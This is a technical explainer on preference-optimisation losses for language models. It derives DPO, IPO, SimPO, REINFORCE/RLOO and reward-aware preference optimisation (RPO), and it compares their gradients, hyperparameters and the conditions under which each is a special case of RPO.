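# Reward-aware preference optimisation: one framework for DPO, IPO, SimPO and REINFORCE-style alignment

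## What do DPO, IPO, SimPO and REINFORCE each optimise?

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) is a family of losses for training language models on judgements of which responses are better, and by how much. Several unrelated methods share the abbreviation. NVIDIA introduced the first RPO loss in 2024. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended it into a framework that they say has several older methods as special cases, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and a version of the reinforcement-learning method REINFORCE. Most of these older methods start from the same trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to an existing model. They differ in how they define the reward and where the training responses come from.

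### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Pre-training on large amounts of text teaches a language model to continue a passage, which is different from answering a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses. This stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to assign high probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two further kinds of training that now accompany SFT: preference fine-tuning, which includes the methods compared here, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

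SFT data contain only responses to imitate. Preference data also contain responses to avoid, and they are often cheaper to collect because people can usually say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer. A typical record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The labeller may be a person or another model. In *SimPO*, for example, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses per prompt from the model they wanted to improve, scored them with the ranking model PairRM, and kept the best and the worst, but did not use the scores any further. Without scores, a pair in which $y_w$ is slightly better looks the same as one in which it is far better. The reward-aware loss restores the size of that difference.

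To turn such choices into numbers, most methods adopt the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference:

$$\Pr(\text{a rater prefers }y_1\text{ to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have the same score, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1 between the scores, they choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%, but no finite gap makes the choice certain. Scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104, so a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt cannot be detected from preference data. The model also cannot represent cycles, in which raters usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because giving each response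 a single score always puts the responses in one order.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, where $r^*(x,y)$ is the network's output. Developers often build the reward model by adding one layer to the SFT model that outputs a single number. The score from a separate reward model, or from a program that checks answers, is called the *explicit reward*.

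### The regularised objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the explicit reward to improve the language model. The model in training is the *policy*, $\pi(y\mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A fixed *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT checkpoint from which training begins, serves as an anchor. The objective is

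$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that optimising the reward without the penalty makes the model's text less coherent.

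This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on it. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r^*(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model, with a partition function $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

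$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ into the bracket leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r^*/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

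Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.73. This falls to 0.52 at $\beta=10$, close to the reference model's 0.5, and rises above 0.9999 at $\beta=0.1$.

For a real model the formula is hard to use directly, since $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could write. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

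$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two of them:

$$r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

In the two-response example at $\beta=1$, the right-hand side is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, which recovers the true gap of 1.

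The same expression also applies to a policy still in training, where it defines the policy's *implicit reward*, $r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. The policy would already be optimal for this reward, or for any reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response some probability, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a constant for each prompt. This constant affects neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so writing rewards this way loses no generality.

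### Three losses for stored pairs

DPO follows from putting the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Write the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and the rejected response as

$$\delta_\pi=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

so that the gap in implicit reward is $\beta\delta_\pi$. The loss for one pair is then

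$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\,\delta_\pi).$$

This is the loss used to train a reward model, with the policy in place of the reward model. No separate network scores the responses, and training needs no new samples. The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\delta_\pi)$. At the start the policy equals the reference, so $\delta_\pi$ is zero and the sigmoid factor is one half. When the implicit reward gap $\beta\delta_\pi$ reaches 3, the factor is about 0.05. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss.

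*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that DPO and RLHF may have different optimal policies even if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences and the reward model recovers the right scores. The policies match only if a further condition holds. When it fails, the policy that solves the RLHF problem does not minimise the DPO loss, because slightly widening that policy's gap in favour of the preferred response lowers the loss.

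Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* because DPO tends to ignore the reference model when preferences are certain or nearly so. If every label favours $y_w$, the Bradley-Terry model implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO pushes the probability of $y_l$ towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. This can happen even when real preferences are less extreme. If raters would choose $y_w$ 80% of the time, the one or two labels collected for a pair can easily all favour it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model has some protection because in practice its training stops well short of infinite scores.

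IPO keeps the KL-regularised objective and changes the reward. In place of a Bradley-Terry score it uses a response's average probability of beating other responses, which can never exceed one. The loss that follows is a squared error with a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\delta_\pi-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

(The original paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$.) The one half comes from reading each pair in both directions. The recorded order has a target of $1/\beta$ and the reversed order a target of zero, and the single target that minimises the sum of the two squared errors is their midpoint. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives a target implicit reward gap of one half for every pair, however strong the preference. Unlike in DPO, widening the gap beyond this target raises the loss.

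For two responses that start out equally likely, with one always preferred, IPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.99 at $\beta=0.1$. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small policies over three actions by gradient descent. DPO moved all the probability to the action that won every comparison, at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when $\beta$ was large. These toy experiments, which involved no language model, show that the failure is a property of the loss, but they provide little evidence about how often it does harm in ordinary training.

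Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the DPO and IPO losses both depend on the policy only through $\delta_\pi$, which is zero whenever the policy equals the reference. For almost any set of preferences, moving the policy away from the reference can lower either loss. Training will therefore change the model even on prompts where the reference was already optimal. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss of this general form can improve the policy on prompts where the reference is weak while preserving it on prompts where the reference is strong.

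SimPO takes aim at a mismatch between the reward that DPO trains and the likelihood that governs generation. When a model writes text, it uses its own probabilities and no reference model enters. DPO can therefore give $y_w$ the higher implicit reward while the policy still assigns $y_l$ the higher average log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues checked the training pairs of a DPO-trained model and found that the two rankings agreed only about half the time. Their loss drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability itself:

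$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Without the division, long responses would tend to score lower. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total log-probability of about −69. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a total of about −102, even though it is more likely token by token. A loss on the totals would have to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to make up the difference, and removing the normalisation did lead to longer and worse text in the SimPO experiments.

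The margin $\gamma$ in SimPO's loss encourages the model to give the preferred response a clear lead over the rejected one. It resembles IPO's target, but it only shifts the sigmoid, so increasing the lead beyond $\gamma$ still reduces the loss. SimPO has no KL term. Meng and colleagues instead rely on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the model close to its starting point, and they report that the divergence stayed small in practice.

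AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare a model's responses to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After correction for length, the SimPO version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model won 21.5% of comparisons, the DPO version 15.1% and the IPO version 11.8%. SimPO differs from DPO in its normalisation, margin and lack of a reference model, so the overall scores don't show which of these differences account for the gain.

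### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

DPO, IPO and SimPO can all work *offline*, from responses collected before training starts. REINFORCE works *online*: at each step it samples new responses from the current policy, scores them with the explicit reward, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its target is the KL-regularised objective itself. Ahmadian and colleagues fold the penalty into the score,

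$$R(x,y)=r^*(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and treat the whole response as a single action that earns $R$.

Sampling a token is a discrete step, so the gradient cannot pass through it in the usual way. REINFORCE gets round this with the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of an average reward into an average that sampling can estimate:

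$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J$ for the objective. (The score $R$ also depends on $\theta$ through the penalty, but the extra term averages to zero.)

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a policy has one parameter and chooses between two responses with equal probability, and raising the parameter favours the first. The rewards are 11 and 10, and the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. A single sample gives a gradient of either +5.5 or −5. The true gradient is the average of the two, 0.25, so most of each sample is noise, which arises because both rewards are large.

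Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the reward removes that common part. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi]$ equals $b$ times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total is always one. With a baseline of 10.5 in the example, the first response contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and the second −0.5 × −0.5, so both samples give 0.25. In real problems the samples do not match exactly, but a baseline close to the expected reward for the prompt has a similar effect.

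REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to work by Kool and others in 2019, gets its baseline from the samples themselves. It draws $K$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the rest:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of +4, while the first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased, since $b$ must not depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies. Each advantage equals the response's score minus the ordinary group average, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$. The implementation in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) holds rewards and baselines constant when it differentiates, so the advantages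 act as fixed weights on the log-probabilities. This matters when comparing RLOO with a loss that differentiates through the implicit reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that noise, the usual objection to REINFORCE, does not prevent learning in fine-tuning, despite the many possible outputs, because the starting model is strong and already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation, RLOO beat both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning method of the time. PPO treats each token as a separate action, limits the size of updates and trains a value model as its baseline, so it can require four models in memory at once. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and instead subtracts the mean reward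 of a group of responses from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

The table lists what each method needs during training. For DPO, IPO and SimPO, a reward model may still have labelled the preference pairs beforehand, as PairRM did for Meng and colleagues.

| Method | Explicit reward | Reference model | Responses compared | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Yes | Pair | No |
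| IPO | No | Yes | Pair | No |
| SimPO | No | No | Pair | No |
| REINFORCE | Yes | For the KL penalty | None; one response is enough | Yes |
| RLOO | Yes | For the KL penalty | Group | Yes |
| PPO | Yes | For the KL penalty | None; uses a value model | Yes |
| GRPO | Yes | For the KL penalty | Group | Yes |

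## How does the reward-aware loss work on a pair of responses?

When a reward model has scored every response, DPO uses the scores only to decide which response in a pair is better. NVIDIA had such scores when it trained Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a chat model released in June 2024. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced the first RPO loss to make fuller use of these scores.

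### Why NVIDIA changed the loss

Over 98% of the data that NVIDIA used for fine-tuning were synthetic. For each prompt, several intermediate models wrote responses, and a judge picked one to prefer and one to reject. For some prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers, the judge could be a program. For most of the others, NVIDIA first used a language model to compare two responses, then switched to its own reward model. On a benchmark category where the two responses are hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better one 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model, which is close to chance. The reward model predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum turns them into one score, so ranking a pair this way also gives the numerical gap between the two responses.

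NVIDIA began its preference training with DPO. This widened the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, as intended, but both probabilities fell, even when the preferred response was good. Long training tended to overfit, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. To limit these problems, NVIDIA added a small SFT loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. It traced the overfitting to DPO ignoring how much better the preferred response is. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse and others were far worse, but DPO widens the probability gap in both cases. When the rejected response is nearly as good as the preferred one, the model "unlearns" a good answer.

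Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show that DPO's push towards an infinite gap can also make the model unlikely to produce good answers. They analyse a simplified setting in which each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. Minimising the DPO loss there requires the probability of each rejected response to go to zero, but the preferred response only needs a nonzero probability. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while almost never writing the preferred responses and placing nearly all its probability on text outside the training data. The setting is idealised because real models share parameters between responses, but Fisch and colleagues argue that it is close to practice, where a model with billions of parameters often sees only one label per pair.

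A preference label alone also doesn't show whether both responses are good, both are poor, or one is good and the other poor. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, argue that raising the probability of one response relative to the other is justified only in the last case. The reward gap helps identify such pairs, but it can't distinguish two good responses from two poor ones, because it is small in both cases.

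*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) addresses the same problem outside language modelling. It deals with tasks in which a program can score any proposed solution exactly. Finding the difference in score between two solutions therefore takes almost no computation, but the standard preference loss discards it. The paper weights the loss for each pair by the normalised reward gap. This changes how strongly each pair affects training, but widening the model's gap between the two solutions still lowers the loss. NVIDIA's method instead gives each pair a target gap, and widening the model's gap beyond that target raises the loss.

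### Matching the two gaps

For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, write the implicit and the target reward gap as

$$a=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)},\qquad b=\eta\,\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big).$$

The RPO loss is the distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=\mathbb{D}\,[\,a\,\|\,b\,].$$

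The coefficient $\eta$ sets the scale of the explicit reward, and $\mathbb{D}$ is any measure that equals zero when $a=b$ and is positive otherwise. Only $a$ changes during offline training, so developers can compute the rewards once, in advance, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy, as Fisch and colleagues point out for their version of the loss. The training loop is then almost the same as for DPO. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by DPO, RPO, and IPO*, a guide to the company's training software, instructs users to include a reward for each of the two responses in every training record. If the rewards are missing, the software fills in default values, so all such pairs have the same target and the loss no longer reflects how far apart the responses are.

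Sun and colleagues consider two distances for pairs. One is the squared distance,

$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{sq}}[a\,\|\,b]=\tfrac12(a-b)^2.$$

The other, which NVIDIA used in 2024, first turns each gap into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(b)$ is the probability that a rater whose scores are $\eta r^*$ would choose $y_1$, and $\sigma(a)$ is the same probability for a rater who scores by the implicit reward. The distance is the KL divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities:

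$$\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}[a\,\|\,b]=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}.$$

RPO with this distance is called RPO-bwd. It has a simple reading in terms of DPO. Suppose that 100 such raters judge a pair with a target gap of 1. About 73 of them choose $y_1$ and 27 choose $y_2$. The average DPO loss over all their labels is

$$-\sigma(b)\log\sigma(a)-\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\sigma(-a),$$

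which differs from $\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}$ only by a term that does not depend on the policy. RPO-bwd is therefore DPO with a fractional label, which the reward model supplies, in place of a single vote.

With either distance, swapping $y_1$ and $y_2$ reverses the sign of both gaps and leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't use the preference label. If the reward model scores the rejected response higher, the target is negative and training goes against the label.

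Both distances had already appeared in other work by June 2024. In February, *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave a loss for any number of responses that has the same gradient as RPO-bwd when there are two. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024), from the same month, also turned rewards into soft labels. Fisch and colleagues studied the squared version in May and cite two other groups that had arrived at it independently. NVIDIA lists their method as related to RPO. Its own report added the general form, which leaves the choice of distance open.

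The name "backward" can mislead because $\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}$ is the divergence from the target to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which Ji and colleagues, like many textbooks, call the *forward* KL. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues also call it "reverse", but print the same formula again under the heading of forward KL. NVIDIA's software has separate settings for the two directions. Viano and colleagues, who used RPO as a baseline, write the divergence in the opposite direction, with the model's distribution first.

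The direction affects training even though both versions reach zero at the same gap. Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives

$$\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)\quad\text{for }\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model}),\qquad \sigma(a)\big(1-\sigma(a)\big)(a-b)\quad\text{for }\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target}).$$

When the target is 1 and the policy strongly favours the wrong response, with an implicit gap of −10, the gradient is −0.73 for RPO-bwd but only −0.0005 for the opposite direction. The latter loss would therefore hardly correct the policy. Viano and colleagues call RPO difficult to tune and blame a lack of smoothness in its loss. But both losses vary smoothly with the gap, so a vanishing gradient is a more plausible cause, if they trained with the direction they wrote down.

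Ji and colleagues nevertheless prefer to put the model first, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$. Their argument concerns the whole distribution over responses when the policy cannot represent the optimum exactly. In that case, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$ tends to spread probability over everything the target covers, including poor responses between its peaks, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$ concentrates it on the main peaks.

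### A worked example

The chain rule connects the gradient for the gap to the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\frac{\partial\mathbb{D}}{\partial a}\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

The reference model and the rewards are constants, so they add no further terms to the gradient. A training step widens the gap in favour of $y_1$ when $\partial\mathbb{D}/\partial a$ is negative and narrows it when the derivative is positive. This derivative is $a-b$ for the squared distance and $\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)$ for RPO-bwd. For DPO, with $y_1$ as the preferred response, it is $\sigma(a)-1$, the same as for RPO-bwd with an infinite target.

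The table compares the three for a typical pair with a target of 1, a near tie with a target of 0.1, and an outlier with a target of 5. The implicit gap starts at 0.

| Target gap $b$ | Implicit gap $a$ | RPO-bwd | DPO | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | +0.21 | −0.27 | +0.90 |
| 0.1 | 2 | +0.36 | −0.12 | +1.90 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
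| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | +0.15 | −0.12 | +1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.50 | −5.00 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.26 | −0.27 | −4.00 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −3.00 |

The values in the DPO column repeat because DPO doesn't use the target. At the start of training, DPO applies a push of 0.50 to the near tie, 20 times as large as RPO-bwd's. Once the implicit gap reaches 1, ten times what the rewards justify, DPO still widens it, while both versions of RPO reduce it. NVIDIA was referring to this case when it wrote about unlearning good responses.

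The two RPO distances differ most on the outlier. Suppose a batch contains one pair of each kind, all with an implicit gap of 0. With the squared distance, the outlier accounts for 96% of the total loss and 82% of the combined size of the three gradients. Its share of the combined gradient size is 66% with RPO-bwd and one third with DPO. If the outlier's target rises from 5 to 10, perhaps because the reward model erred, its squared-distance gradient doubles, while its RPO-bwd gradient rises only from 0.493 to just under 0.500.

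The drawback of this protection is that RPO-bwd hardly distinguishes between large gaps. If the target is 10 and the policy has reached 5, the squared distance still gives a gradient of −5, but RPO-bwd gives only −0.007, because the policy already predicts a choice probability of 99.3% against the target's 99.995%. RPO-bwd is more sensitive to errors when the target gap is small. Overshooting by 0.1 produces a gradient of about 0.025 when the target is 0.1, but 0.0006 when it is 5. Whether this is desirable depends on the reward model. It makes sense if large score differences are unreliable or if it only matters that one response is "much better", but it is less useful if the exact size of a large gap carries information.

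### The optimum and the roles of β and η

Suppose that the loss is zero for every possible pair of responses to a prompt. Then $a=b$ for every pair, and moving the terms for each response to its own side gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\eta\,r^*(x,y_1)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}-\eta\,r^*(x,y_2).$$

Both sides have the same form, so this quantity must be the same for all responses to the prompt. Call it $c(x)$. Solving for the policy gives

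$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{c(x)/\beta}\,e^{\eta r^*(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,r^*(x,y)\right).$$

This is the solution of the KL-regularised objective, with $\beta/\eta$ as the strength of the penalty. Fisch and colleagues prove the result for the squared distance with $\eta=1$. Their proof requires finite rewards, a reference model that gives every response nonzero probability, and training data that cover all pairs of responses. It does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

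Stored data never cover all pairs, so a policy can fit every compared pair and still be far from optimal. For example, a prompt might have three responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. At $\eta/\beta=1$ the optimal probabilities are 58%, 21% and 21%. If the data compare only the first two responses, any policy that makes the first $e\approx2.72$ times as likely as the second has zero loss. One such policy gives them 7.3% and 2.7% and puts the other 90% on the response that nobody compared. A finite target keeps the ratio between two responses finite, but it does not stop both probabilities from falling. NVIDIA kept the SFT loss on preferred responses when it moved from DPO to RPO, with a weight of 0.00001. *Iterative reasoning preference optimisation*, a separate method, also adds a likelihood term to a preference loss, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to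 Agentic AI* (2026) uses the abbreviation RPO for a method with such a term.

The optimal policy depends on $\eta$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $\eta/\beta$, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Ji and colleagues prove a matching result for a general form of the regularised objective, with one temperature for the policy and another for the reward. In RPO notation these temperatures are $\beta$ and $1/\eta$, and the optimum depends only on their product, $\beta/\eta$.

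For the squared distance, the ratio is very nearly all that matters during training as well, because

$$\tfrac12\big(\beta\,\delta_\pi-\eta\,\Delta\big)^2=\eta^2\cdot\tfrac12\left(\frac{\beta}{\eta}\,\delta_\pi-\Delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta_\pi$ is the difference in log-ratios, as before, and $\Delta$ is the explicit reward gap before scaling. With the ratio held fixed, changing $\eta$ multiplies the loss for every pair by the same factor. Adam, the optimiser that Sun and colleagues used, rescales its steps according to the size of recent gradients, so it largely cancels a common factor. They accordingly fixed $\eta$ at 1 for this distance and tuned only $\beta$.

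RPO-bwd has no such shortcut, because the sigmoid compresses large gaps more than small ones. At the start of training with $\eta=1$, two pairs with explicit gaps of 0.2 and 1 have gradients of 0.05 and 0.23, so the second pair has 4.6 times the influence of the first. At $\eta=10$ the gradients are 0.38 and 0.50, a ratio of only 1.3, and at $\eta=100$ they are practically equal. Raising $\beta$ in proportion to $\eta$ would keep the optimum the same in all three cases. When both coefficients are small, $\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}$ is close to $(a-b)^2/8$ and weights pairs like the squared distance. When $\eta$ is large, early training resembles DPO. In practice, the weights influence which gaps the policy matches well, because training stops early and the same parameters have to fit every pair. They would make no difference if the policy could bring the loss to zero on every pair.

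A suitable $\eta$ also depends on how the reward model was trained. Differences between a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores are log-odds, so at $\eta=1$ the target probability $\sigma(b)$ equals the predicted share of raters who would choose $y_1$. The Nemotron reward model predicts ratings, and differences between ratings have no fixed conversion to probabilities. A difference of 0.2 gives a target probability of 55% at $\eta=1$, 88% at $\eta=10$ and almost 100% at $\eta=100$.

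In 2024, NVIDIA fixed $\eta$ at 1 and searched $\beta$ values between 0.001 and 1. It started training from the DPO-trained model, which was also the first reference model, and used 300,000 preference pairs, filtered less strictly for quality than the DPO data. For offline RPO-bwd, Sun and colleagues tuned both coefficients, with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.01 and $\eta$ between 1 and 100, so $\eta/\beta$ ranged from 100 to 100,000.

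Such ratios put the optimum far from the reference model. With $\eta=10$ and $\beta=0.01$, an explicit gap of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of 200 in log-ratios, so the relative probability of the two responses must change by a factor of $e^{200}$. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, two responses of 400 tokens each need an average shift of only 0.25 per token, upwards in one response and downwards in the other. This is still a large change for a pair with a modest difference in reward. At these settings, how far the policy actually moves depends partly on the number of training steps and the learning rate, as well as on $\beta$.

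## Which offline methods are exact special cases?

Sun and colleagues list eight offline methods that they say RPO recovers, given the right distance, target gap and reference model. A match is exact when, for every policy, the two losses differ only by a positive factor or a term that does not depend on the policy. Their gradients then point in the same direction throughout training. Five of the eight methods match exactly. For two others, Sun and colleagues specify a reward but no distance. The eighth, SimPO, matches only in a narrow case.

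| Method | Distance | Target gap $b$ | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | RPO-bwd | Infinite | Exact in the limit |
| Conservative DPO | RPO-bwd | $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ for every pair | Exact |
| IPO | Squared | ½ for every pair | Exact, up to a factor |
| Distilled DPO | Squared | Gap between reward-model scores | Exact, up to a factor |
| BRAIn | RPO-bwd | Gap between reward-model scores | Exact at $\beta=\eta=1$ |
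| Direct Nash Optimization | Not specified | Gap in average win probability | Reward only |
| SteerLM 2.0 | Not specified | Gap in a log probability ratio | Reward only |
| SimPO | RPO-bwd | Infinite | Only with $\gamma=0$ and equal lengths |

### Constant targets: DPO, conservative DPO and IPO

RPO-bwd is DPO with a fractional label, $\sigma(b)$. Ordinary DPO gives the preferred response the whole label, so $\sigma(b)$ has to equal 1. No finite gap achieves this, but DPO is the limit as the target grows:

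$$\lim_{b\to\infty}\mathbb{D}^{\text{bwd}}[a\,\|\,b]=-\log\sigma(a)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}.$$

Conservative DPO, which Sun and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Mitchell, allows for labelling errors. If a developer thinks that each recorded preference is correct with probability $c$, the loss is

$$-c\log\sigma(a)-(1-c)\log\sigma(-a).$$

The conservative DPO loss equals the RPO-bwd loss with the target $b=\sigma^{-1}(c)=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, plus a constant. At $c=0.9$ the target is 2.20, and training narrows any gap wider than that. Some developers may be using conservative DPO without knowing it, because NVIDIA's default values for missing rewards turn RPO-bwd into this method. For example, a default gap of 1 would correspond to $c=0.73$ at $\eta=1$.

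For IPO, the squared distance with a target of one half gives

$$\tfrac12\left(\beta\,\delta_\pi-\tfrac12\right)^2=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\left(\delta_\pi-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2=\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}.$$

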